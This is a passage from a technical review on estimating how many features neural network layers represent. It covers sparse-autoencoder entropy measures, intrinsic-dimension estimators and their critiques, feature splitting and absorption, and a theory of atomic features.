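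They take the plateau as a sign that F measures the network's own structure, and attribute the growth under a weak penalty to feature splitting. Splitting does raise F, since dividing a latent with share p into two equal halves adds p ln 2 to the entropy and so multiplies F by 2^p. If every latent splits this way, F doubles. But the penalty could also produce a plateau by keeping extra latents from being used, whether or not the network has more features. The parity tasks limit the number of meaningful features but don't determine it exactly, so they can't be used to tell which penalty gives the right count.

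The evidence for treating F as an absolute number comes mainly from transformers that reverse or sort short lists. Some had weights compiled from a written program, and others learned the task. In both kinds, F was 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. Bereska and colleagues then compressed these transformers' activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The compiled reversal model started with 45 dimensions and a ψ of about 0.3, and ψ rose toward 1 as they removed dimensions. Once the number of dimensions reached F, removing more lowered F as well, and the model eventually stopped working.

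This fits the idea that F is the number of dimensions the task needs. However, ψ never rose above 1 in these transformers, probably because the tasks' features are active on most inputs, which leaves little room for superposition. We can't tell from this result whether a ψ of 10 in a language model means 10 features per dimension.

### The results for Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They ran 20,000 texts through the model and used existing SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. In the second MLP layer (MLP 1, counting from zero), about 21,000 latents were active at least once, but the effective number of features was 5,600.

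F rose in the early layers, fell through the middle ones, rose again and then dropped at the end. It was highest for MLP outputs, lower for the residual stream and lowest for attention outputs. Bereska and colleagues compare the early peak to the hump found in studies of intrinsic dimension. But the profile comes from one model, and six layers are very few for a pattern with two rises and two falls.

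The paper gives two values for MLP 1. The main text reports 5,600 features, but the plot's caption gives a peak of 10,000. Both also give the number of features as 20 times the number of neurons, which fits only the 10,000. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE latents, lists the SAE for this layer as reading the MLP output, which has the same width as Pythia-70M's residual stream, 512 dimensions (*Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Dividing 10,000 by 512 gives 19.5, while dividing 5,600 by 512 gives 10.9. The paper doesn't explain why the text reports 5,600.

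Calling those 512 dimensions "neurons" is also imprecise. The MLP layer has 2,048 actual neurons, whose contributions add up to the 512 numbers of the output. The effective number of features per neuron would be 2.7 or 4.9.

The gap between 21,000 and 5,600 comes from how unequal the shares are. Bereska and colleagues report that the shares follow a power law, with a few latents taking large shares and many taking tiny ones. If the i-th largest share is proportional to i^(−0.8), then F for 21,000 active latents is about 5,400, close to 5,600, while the Hill number of order 2 is only about 450. The same latents can thus give a count of 21,000, 5,400 or 450, depending on how much weight we give to the rare ones.

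Under a power law like this, F also keeps increasing as the dictionary grows. If an SAE with 210,000 active latents followed the same curve, F would be about 42,000. The entropy formula gives each rare latent little weight, but their combined share can still be large if the dictionary keeps adding them.

Bereska and colleagues say that F levels off after about 20,000 samples. That is also the number of texts they used, so if each sample is one text, they could not have seen any later growth, including growth from rare latents, which would be the last to appear.

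### Whether the effective number counts neurons

According to Bereska and colleagues, F is the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They describe a layer with a ψ of 2 as simulating twice as many "virtual neurons" as it has real ones. They base this interpretation on Shannon's source coding theorem. Under this theorem, a lossless code for symbols with known probabilities needs an average length of at least H per symbol, measured in the same units as the entropy. A source with e^H equally likely symbols has the same minimum. This makes e^H an effective alphabet size, but the theorem doesn't establish how many dimensions a layer needs.

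If interference-free means that the feature directions don't overlap, each feature needs its own dimension, however rare it is. The example with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 therefore needs four neurons, although its F of 2.56 implies that three should be enough. F is lower than the number of features whenever the shares are unequal, so by this standard it underestimates the number of neurons needed.

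F can instead be too high if we allow a nonlinear decoder to remove the interference. Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU decoder exactly recovers the features in the earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, as long as only one is active at a time. If the three features are equally common and equally strong, F is 3, even though two dimensions are enough to represent them.

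F also doesn't depend on which features occur together. For example, if two layers each use 1,000 features equally, but one has a single active feature per input and the other has 100, their shares are identical and F is 1,000 for both. Yet the first layer has only 1,000 possible sets of active features, while the second may have about 10¹⁴⁰. The source coding argument assumes that each feature is a symbol sent on its own, which is true only of the first layer.

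Adding a feature can even lower F if the new feature's share of the total activation is large enough. Bereska and colleagues incorrectly state that any new feature with a positive share raises F. Two latents with equal shares have an F of 2. If a third latent takes 90% of the total activation, the shares become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and F drops to 1.48. In a large dictionary with 5,600 effective features, one extra latent with a 10% share would reduce F to about 3,300. The dense latents discussed earlier could have this effect because they are active so often.

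F is therefore better understood as a diversity index for latents, weighted by activation, than as a minimum number of neurons. Bereska and colleagues come close to saying this in their discussion of limitations, where they call the measure a "proxy for representational complexity rather than literal feature count".

### Comparing networks under the same settings

Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks or layers measured with identical SAE settings, because changing the settings shifts all the values. Changing the settings can also more than double the number of alive latents. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports three SAEs with 196,608 latents each, all trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-2.8B. As the penalty weight rose from 0.00001 to 0.000035, the number of alive latents rose from about 84,000 (43%) to 188,000 (96%).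 The effective number should change less if the additional latents rarely activate, but the paper doesn't report it.

F also depends on the type of SAE. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the most frequently active latent was typically active more often in SAEs with a ReLU or similar threshold than in those that keep only the k most active latents. If such a latent is also strong, it takes a large share and lowers F. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents that change from one training run to another are active less often on average. F has the advantage of tending to give these latents less weight.

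With the settings held fixed, Bereska and colleagues found several changes that a bound based on width or capacity alone would not predict. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, cut the effective number of features on the parity tasks by up to half. In a network learning modular addition, F fell sharply just when the network went from only memorizing examples to answering new ones correctly.

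They also tested a hypothesis from Elhage and colleagues that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are images slightly altered to cause errors. If so, training a network to resist such inputs should reduce superposition. This training lowered F by up to 60% in image classifiers with ten classes, but in those with two classes F rose to as much as twice its original value. Wider networks were more likely to show an increase. In ResNet-18, a deep network, the effective number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late layers.

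These comparisons mostly follow the same layer before and after a change. Comparing different layers of a network is harder, because identical training settings don't produce equally good SAEs. The SAEs for Pythia-70M all had the same dictionary size and penalty weight, but L0 for the MLP-output SAEs alone ranged from 5 in MLP 0 to 160 in MLP 3. The SAE for MLP 1, where F peaked, explained only 85% of the variance, compared with 97% for MLP 0 and 99% for MLP 2. On a batch of 512 tokens, 44% of the latents for MLP 1 were active at least once, compared with 25% for MLP 3, so a plain count of active latents dips similarly in the middle of the network. The dip therefore doesn't depend on the entropy formula, but it could come from the SAEs rather than the layers.

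## Intrinsic dimension and what it says about the number of features

Researchers compute intrinsic dimension from the distances between activation vectors, so unlike most of the estimates so far, it doesn't depend on how someone trained an SAE. It is the number of coordinates needed to locate a vector among its neighbors. If all the vectors in a layer of width 4,096 lie on one curved sheet, two coordinates are enough to locate any of them, so the intrinsic dimension is two. Mathematicians call such a sheet, of any dimension, a *manifold*.

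Formally, the intrinsic dimension at a point is m if halving the radius of a small ball around that point divides the share of the data inside the ball by 2ᵐ. Halving the radius leaves half of the data in the ball on a line (m = 1) and a quarter on a sheet (m = 2). Strictly, the rule has to hold in the limit as the radius shrinks to zero.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbors

Real datasets have too few points to shrink the ball very far. TwoNN, an estimator Facco and colleagues published in 2017, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbor (r₁) and its second-nearest neighbor (r₂).

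Suppose the data evenly fill an m-dimensional region around the point. The ball that reaches out to the second neighbor has exactly one other point inside it, the first neighbor, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The volume of a ball is proportional to the m-th power of its radius, so the first neighbor lies within a distance s with probability (s/r₂)ᵐ. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds a number t whenever r₁ is smaller than r₂/t, which gives

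P(μ > t) = t^(−m).

Neither the density of the data nor the width of the layer appears in this formula. It also implies that ln μ has an exponential distribution with an average of 1/m, so inverting the average over all points gives the estimate:

m ≈ 1 / (average of ln μ).

For example, take five points on a line at positions 0, 1, 4, 10 and 12.

| Position | r₁ | r₂ | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
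| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 1.099 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.288 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 3.00 | 1.099 |
| 12 | 2 | 8 | 4.00 | 1.386 |

The last column averages 1.052, so the estimate is 0.95, close to the true dimension of 1. Getting this close with five points is luck, since the standard error is about m/√5, or 0.45. The estimate would hardly change if the points lay along a curve in 4,096 dimensions, provided the curve was nearly straight over the distance to each point's second neighbor.

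In higher dimensions the estimate depends on much smaller differences. At m = 20, ln μ averages 0.05, so the second neighbor is typically about 5% farther away than the first. At m = 100 the difference is about 1%.

Two other common estimators use more neighbors. The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel takes the distances r₁ to r_J from a point to its J nearest neighbors and computes

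m ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r_J/r_j) over j = 1, …, J − 1).

With J = 2, this estimator uses the same ratio as TwoNN. The other estimator, Gride, compares the distances from a point to its neighbors of rank j and 2j, such as the first and second or the second and fourth. Increasing j gives an estimate of the dimension at a larger scale. Noise can dominate at small scales and curvature at large ones, so researchers look for a range of j over which the estimate is stable.

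### Where the estimated dimension peaks

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, made the first systematic profiles of intrinsic dimension across layers. They ran 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories of the ImageNet dataset through 14 image classifiers. In most of the networks, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers and then fell, a shape they called a hunchback. For two families of classifiers, VGG and ResNet, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, and ended near 10. An untrained VGG network had a flat profile, so the hunchback came from training.

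Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found an early peak in intrinsic dimension in transformers trained on proteins and images too. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sequence to get one point per sequence. On about 25,000 protein sequences, the estimate peaked at 20, 25 and 32 in models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The peak took up roughly the first third of the layers, after which the estimate fell to between 5 and 7 and rose again at the end. On 90,000 ImageNet pictures, the estimate peaked at 25, 28 and 32 in three image transformers, and the two larger ones had a second, lower peak near the output.

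Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed profiles for language models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They applied Gride to the residual stream of five models, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, at the last token of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed web corpus. All the estimates were in the tens or lower. In four of the models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Cheng and colleagues link the peak to abstract processing of language, partly because these layers were the first whose vectors worked well for other tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

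Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured intrinsic dimension in six smaller models on Wikipedia text, using the vectors at every token position, about 1,800 per layer. The dimension peaked at roughly 40% to 60% of the depth.

| Model | Width | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
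| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The TwoNN peaks barely change as the width increases from 768 to 2,048, which Mabrok takes as a sign that models use only 1% to 3% of their dimensions. However, the maximum-likelihood peaks rise in every family, by 10% to 17%. For OPT-1.3B, the two methods' estimates for the same vectors differ by 39%, far more than the TwoNN estimates differ between models.

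Later measurements put the peak in various places, and some found none:

- Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, tested 28 language models on multiple-choice questions, using the last token of each question. Most estimates lay between 5 and 37. The MLP outputs had a hump in the middle layers, but the residual stream of the same models changed more smoothly and often in one direction.
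- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, found a peak in the middle-to-deep layers of two models that send each token to a few of many small subnetworks, or experts.
- Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, measured a small vision transformer on 1,000 images and found the peak at layer 8 of 12.
- Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern, a dip in the middle layers. They worked mainly with Qwen3 models and collected the last-position vectors at each step as a model wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems.

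The estimates seem to have some practical use. Wang and colleagues gave the layers with higher estimates fewer but larger experts, keeping each layer's parameters and computation nearly constant. Their larger model averaged 56.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 56.0% for the best design that treated all layers alike. But a relation found in one kind of network may not hold in another. Ansuini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the estimate at the last hidden layer and the error rate across their image classifiers. Joshi and colleagues found only a weak and variable relation between the estimates and accuracy in language models.

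The estimate also depends on the inputs. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of their texts, the estimate stayed low at every layer. Joshi and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the estimate at the last layer. Neither change affects the model's weights, so the layer can represent the same features as before. The estimate therefore describes how the activations vary over a particular sample of inputs, and Zhang and colleagues may disagree with the others partly because they used different inputs.

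### Why dimension is not a feature count

Even a perfect measurement of intrinsic dimension would not give the number of features. Suppose a layer represents a million sparse features, of which 20 are active on each input, with strengths that vary independently. Near any activation vector, only those 20 strengths can vary, so the vectors fill a 20-dimensional region, provided none of the 20 feature directions is a combination of the others. A layer with ten million features and 20 active would also have a dimension of 20. If the features could only be on or off, the possible vectors would be isolated points and the dimension would be zero.

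The dimension in this example equals k, the number of features active at once, but TwoNN would not necessarily recover it. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 active features from a million, so among 10,000 inputs, practically no two would have the same set. A vector and its nearest neighbor would therefore differ in which features were active, not just in how strongly they were active. The ratio of neighbor distances would reflect how far apart different sets of features lie, and the estimate might not be close to 20.

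Real features also don't vary independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on two small language models suggested that SAEs with 32,768 latents should have about 200 active at once. If 200 features varied independently, the dimension would be 200, but estimates for language models are mostly below 40. Features that rise and fall together would lower the true dimension, and the estimators can also underestimate it, so an estimate of 20 isn't evidence that only 20 features are active.

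A single variable can also need many latents. Suppose a layer represents the time of day as a position on a circle, which has an intrinsic dimension of one, like the circle of weekdays described earlier. If an SAE can use only one latent at a time, it has to cover the circle with separate directions. With n evenly spaced latents, the worst case is a vector midway between two neighboring latents. It is at an angle of π/n to each, which leaves sin²(π/n) of its squared length unexplained. Keeping this share below 1% takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.1% takes 100. The number of latents therefore depends on how much error is tolerated, even though the intrinsic dimension is always one.

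Intrinsic dimension gives a lower limit on the number of features. If each feature has a single direction and a strength, N features supply at most N independent coordinates, so a true intrinsic dimension of 20 would mean that the layer represents at least 20 features. This limit is very weak for a layer in which SAEs find thousands or millions of latents.

### The argument that the estimates are not dimensions

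Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the published profiles don't follow intrinsic dimension at all. Their main argument has three premises:

1. Every layer is a *Lipschitz map*, which means that there is a fixed limit, L, on the factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.
2. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the intrinsic dimension.
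3. The estimates rise in the early layers.

If all three are true, the estimates can't be tracking the true dimension. A constant underestimate wouldn't explain the mismatch, because the estimates would still rise and fall with the true dimension.

The second premise, that a layer can't raise the dimension of the data, is a theorem with a short proof. If the layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L, all the data within a distance r of an input end up within Lr of the corresponding output. The ball of radius Lr around the output then holds at least as large a share of the data as the original ball did. The dimension measures how fast this share shrinks as the radius goes to zero, and a fixed factor like L doesn't affect that rate in the limit. The share therefore can't shrink faster after the layer than before it, so the dimension can't be higher. It can be lower, as when a layer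 squashes a sheet into a line.

The first premise also holds for practical purposes. Weighted sums, ReLUs and the usual normalization steps are all Lipschitz. As Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge, standard attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but it is on any bounded set of inputs.

The weak point in applying the theorem to a transformer is that a layer is a Lipschitz map of the whole sequence of vectors, while the measurements cover only the last one. Attention computes the last token's new vector from the vectors at all earlier positions as well as its own. Suppose a text has two tokens, and each token's vector varies along one direction, independently of the other. If attention copies the first token's value into a perpendicular direction of the last vector, that vector's dimension rises from one to two. The theorem still holds, because the whole sequence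 already had a dimension of two.

This is roughly what one would expect in the early layers of a language model. At the input, the last vector contains information only about the last token and perhaps its position. The following layers add information about the other 19 tokens in each of Cheng and colleagues' passages. Schulte and Rügamer describe this flow of information but still treat the rise in three language models as a violation of the theorem. The theorem would apply if someone measured the vectors at all positions in each text together, as a single point.

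The case is even clearer for vision transformers, where Schulte and Rügamer, like Kapil and Upla, measured the vector of a special token that collects information about the whole image. This vector starts out the same for every image, so its dimension is zero at the input and must rise for the token to carry any continuous information about the image. The theorem doesn't apply to the averages Valeriani and colleagues used either, because a layer's average output isn't determined by its average input.

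The argument does work for the image classifiers of Ansuini and colleagues. Each point there was a layer's complete output, and later layers computed their outputs from it alone. Schulte and Rügamer repeated these measurements and found that the estimates rose even within a single category of images. In these networks, the rising part of the hump can't be a rise in true dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer have a second argument for language models, which doesn't depend on Lipschitz maps. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible texts can be listed one by one, and each text that can occur has some positive probability. Any ball around that text's activation vector, however small, contains at least that share of the data. Below some radius, halving the radius barely changes the share of the data inside the ball, so the dimension is zero at every layer.

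This closes the gap left by the first argument, since a dimension that is always zero never rises. But by the same reasoning, anything a computer stores with a limited number of digits, including a digital image, has a dimension of zero. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because light varies continuously and pixels only approximate it, whereas no smooth path leads from one word to another. The two kinds of input do differ in this way, but whether the difference affects the estimates depends on the distances at which the estimators work.

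### What the estimates measure at a finite scale

Dimension is defined in the limit as the radius goes to zero, but an estimator uses the distances between sampled neighbors. A row of dots 1 millimeter apart strictly has dimension zero, yet someone who sampled dots several centimeters apart would correctly say that they lie along a line. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are around 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token texts. A sample of 10,000 is far too sparse to show whether the possible activation vectors are isolated points, so its estimate describes how they are arranged at a much larger scale.

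At such a scale, a Lipschitz map can raise the measured dimension. For example, if 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 0.01 units wide, neighbors are roughly one unit apart, so the width is negligible and TwoNN gives about 1. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 100,000, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN gives about 2. The true dimension is two before and after, and the map is Lipschitz with constant 100,000.

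Ansuini and colleagues produced a similar effect with handwritten digits. They brightened each image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels, which stretched the dataset along one direction. The estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3, even though adding an independent source of variation can't lower the true dimension. The estimate rose in the early layers of a network trained on the brightened digits, but not in those of a network trained on the original digits. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that early layers remove such dominant but irrelevant variation, which makes the remaining directions measurable.

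*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains rising estimates the same way: multiplying one coordinate of the data by a large factor reduces the measured dimension to one. In its own experiments with convolutional networks on artificial data, the estimate decreased at every layer.

These results support Schulte and Rügamer's conclusion that an estimate can change differently from the true dimension. They also suggest that the estimate follows the number of directions in which the data vary by an amount comparable to the distance between neighbors. The theorem, which concerns infinitely small distances, rules out treating the profiles as the dimension of an underlying manifold, at least for the image classifiers, but it doesn't refute them as estimates of this number of directions.

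A finite-scale estimate is most useful if it stays the same over a wide range of scales, and Ansuini and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both checked for this. But in high dimensions the range is narrow. If the dimension is 20, the 64th neighbor is only about 64^(1/20), or 1.23, times as far away as the first, so going from the first to the 64th tests stability over a 23% change in distance.

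More data hardly helps, because in high dimensions the distance between neighbors shrinks slowly as points are added. If 10,000 points evenly fill a 20-dimensional ball, the nearest neighbor of the center is typically 63% of the way to the edge, and halving that distance would take about a million times as many points. The estimators assume constant density between a point and its neighbors, which is hard to guarantee over such distances.

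This is one reason the estimators underestimate the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer sampled 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, and both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator fell further below the true value as the dimension increased. Ansuini and colleagues had already warned that estimates above about 20 should count as lower bounds. Mabrok's six TwoNN peaks are all close to 20, so they may be similar partly because TwoNN compresses differences between high dimensions.

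But bias can't fully explain the low values. TwoNN gave about 18 for the last hidden layer of VGG-16. When Ansuini and colleagues applied it to artificial Gaussian data with the same covariances, the estimate was about 100 times larger. Since the estimator can return such large values, the low value for the real layer must reflect structure in its activations beyond the covariances.

### Eigenvalue entropy and effective rank

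Schulte and Rügamer also asked why the estimates rise and fall. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia texts through versions of Llama, Mistral and Pythia and recorded the distances between last-token vectors. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbors grew by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to 1 and raises the estimate. For instance, if r₁ and r₂ grow from 1.0 and 1.2 to 2.0 and 2.2, the ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1, and the estimate for a set of such points rises from 5.5 to 10.5.

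Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of this growth. It can't be the width, which is 4,096 at every layer, and the average angle between vectors changed little. The vectors got longer with depth, but that alone can't explain the rise in the estimate, because multiplying every vector by 10 leaves the ratios used in the estimate unchanged. The vectors must also spread into more directions, which they measured with *eigenvalue entropy*.

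This measure applies the entropy formula behind the effective number of features to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the variances along perpendicular directions) instead of to latents. If the entropy is S, the effective number of directions is e^S. A related quantity, the *effective rank*, uses the square roots of the variances (the singular values) instead, which gives weak directions more weight. If four directions have 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the variance, e^S is 2.6 and the effective rank is 3.6.

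In all three language models, the entropy rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the Gride estimate. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar match in vision transformers and image classifiers. Kapil and Upla found that their vision transformer's TwoNN estimates grew and then leveled off during training, as the effective rank had in their earlier work. A Lipschitz map can raise entropy by stretching the weaker directions, but it cannot raise intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the profiles show how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

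This plausibly explains the shape of the profiles, but the two quantities aren't interchangeable. Schulte and Rügamer plotted them on separate axes, so the match is in shape, not value. The Gaussian data of Ansuini and colleagues had a TwoNN estimate about 100 times that of the real layer, even though they had the same covariances and therefore essentially the same eigenvalue entropy.

Another linear measure also differed from TwoNN. Ansuini and colleagues counted the directions needed to cover 90% of the variance in each layer of VGG-16. This count changed across layers in much the same way in the trained and untrained networks, while the TwoNN estimate rose and then fell only after training. At the last hidden layer, the count was about 200 and the TwoNN estimate was 18. This is weaker evidence than the Gaussian test because a 90% cutoff isn't the same as entropy, but it also suggests that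 neighbor distances contain information that the variances don't.

Eigenvalue entropy doesn't count features either, as the two earlier examples show. The table's values hold if the million sparse features have equal variances and random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and if the points are evenly spaced around the circle.

| Quantity | A million features, 20 active | One variable on a circle |
|---|---|---|
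| Intrinsic dimension | 20 | 1 |
| Exponential of eigenvalue entropy | just under 4,096 | 2 |
| Latents needed | 1,000,000 | 32, for an error below 1% with one active |

With ten million features instead of one million, the first row would still be 20 and the second would still be just under 4,096.

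## Whether a layer has one correct number of features

A layer may not have a true number of features, N, that a good enough method would find, which would make the estimates described so far harder to interpret. When researchers train larger dictionaries on the same layer, the latents change what they represent as well as growing in number, and some structure in the activations doesn't divide neatly into separate directions. However, a theory published in 2026 gives conditions under which N is well defined, and several researchers now argue that the network's own neurons are the right units.

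### One latent becomes eleven

Templeton and colleagues found a latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents. In its place, the dictionary of 4 million had two more specific latents, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven. These latents had directions close to that of the original.

Several explanations are possible, and they imply different counts. The model might have at least eleven San Francisco features, which the smaller dictionaries lumped together. It might instead have one San Francisco feature and separate features for prisons, parks and so on, in which case the largest dictionary has latents for combinations, such as "prison in San Francisco" for Alcatraz. Or the activations for San Francisco might form a continuous region that a dictionary can divide as finely as its size allows, in which case no number of latents is correct.

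In other cases the count depends on how finely we choose to describe the input. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE with about 16,000 latents for the first layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. It had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a linear classifier to recognize a starting letter from only a few latents. If the classifier did much better with two latents than with one, they treated the two as one split feature. But the two "L" latents counted as one feature only because the target was "starts with L", and they would have counted as two if the target had been "starts with a capital L".

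### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Chanin and Wilken-Smith's team also found a more harmful effect, which they named *absorption*. It occurs when one feature (the child) appears only with a more general one (the parent). For example, "the word 'short'" appears only with "starts with S".

Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, both with strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. An absorbing dictionary replaces the child's latent with a merged one that points halfway between the two directions. Its parent latent is active only when the child is absent.

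| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 75% | no active latents | no active latents |
| parent only | 20% | parent latent at 1 | parent latent at 1 |
| parent and child | 5% | parent latent at 1, child latent at 1 | merged latent at 1.41 |
| Average L0 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of activations | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but training favors the absorbing one because it has a lower L0 and a lower sparsity penalty. This happens without superposition, because each of the two features has its own dimension.

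Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned all of them exactly. When they made one feature occur only with the most common one, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still represented the other two correctly.

The researchers found the same pattern in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. A latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" was inactive on the word "short", while a latent specific to that word was active. The direction of the "short" latent overlapped by only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear classifier, about a fifth of the main latent's overlap. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the word's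 first letter far more than switching off any other latent. This effect vanished once the researchers removed the S direction from the latent. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the dictionary size or L0 helped only partly.

Both dictionaries in the table have two latents, so absorption changes what the latents represent but not how many there are. Absorption can lower the number of latents if the parent never occurs without a child. Suppose a parent has ten children, and exactly one of them is present whenever the parent is. There are eleven features, but ten latents that each combine the parent with one child reconstruct everything, with one latent active at a time instead of two.

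The same preference for sparsity can also raise the count. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", because then only one latent has to be active per object instead of two. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, 200 features could become 10,000 latents.

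### Large dictionaries combine what small ones separate

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a *canonical* set of units, defined as unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

Their first method, stitching, takes a latent from a larger SAE and adds it to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call the latent *novel*. If the error rises, the combined SAE represents the same information twice, and the new latent should replace similar ones instead. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the latents by overlap. In the GPT-2 SAEs, latents that overlapped by less than 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error.

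They moved in stages from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the others in groups. Adding latents raised L0, swapping them lowered it, and both steps reduced the error on average. The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but we'd expect that if the layer had a definite number of features and the dictionaries hadn't reached it.

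The swapped latents are a bigger problem for a definite count. Some were narrower versions of one earlier latent, as in ordinary splitting, but others resembled several earlier latents at once, as a "blue square" latent resembles both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into units including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These units resembled latents from smaller SAEs of the same layer. A dictionary can therefore grow by recombining features that a smaller one already had.

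The model may still have a separate Einstein feature despite the Einstein result. Related concepts can have overlapping directions, so such a feature could lie partly along the directions for scientists and Germany. The model would also need more information to distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists, such as Max Planck. Leask and colleagues remain uncertain whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

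### Curved features

Some features may not correspond to single directions. For example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday circle described earlier, and a similar one for months, in language models. Leask and colleagues report that a cluster of latents reconstructs the weekday circle in GPT-2. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) showed that dictionaries can cover one curved feature with many latents, a possibility that made the scaling curves hard to interpret.

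The number of latents needed to reconstruct a circle depends on how many can be active at once. If only one can be active at a time, a close reconstruction takes dozens. If several can be active, three latents can reconstruct the circle exactly, provided it lies off to one side of the origin, as it does when all the weekdays share a "day of the week" direction. The three latents' directions point to the corners of a triangle drawn around the circle so that each side touches it, and every point on the circle is a mixture of those corners.

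Three is also the minimum number of latents, since the circle and its offset from the origin span three dimensions. But rotating the triangle around the circle by any angle gives three directions that work equally well, so a curved feature can have a definite number of latents without having a definite list of directions.

### A theory in which the count is definite

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, worked out when such ambiguities disappear. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and assume that a layer has M *atomic features*, or atoms, with three properties:

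- Every activation vector is exactly a sum of atom directions multiplied by positive strengths, with at most K atoms active.
- No combination of up to 2K directions, with positive or negative weights, comes close to canceling out.
- Every set of K atoms occurs together on some inputs, with strengths so varied that no finite list of fixed linear relations describes them.

They prove that only one efficient dictionary then exists. Any other dictionary that satisfies the no-canceling rule and reconstructs every vector exactly with M directions and at most K active must consist of the same atoms in a different order. Every exact dictionary must sometimes use at least K active directions, and one with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K. The number of features is therefore M, regardless of the dictionary size anyone chooses.

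The "blue square" example shows why the third condition matters. If colors and shapes are simply on or off, a "blue square" latent reconstructs every blue square perfectly, so the activations provide no basis for choosing six latents over nine. If their strengths vary, the merged latent can't reconstruct every blue square. For a square with "blue" at 1 and "square" at 0.5, a latent pointing halfway between the two leaves 10% of the vector's squared length unexplained. Whether strengths vary independently depends on the model, and researchers could measure this for features they have already identified. The theorem also requires inputs that combine any two atoms, including two colors.

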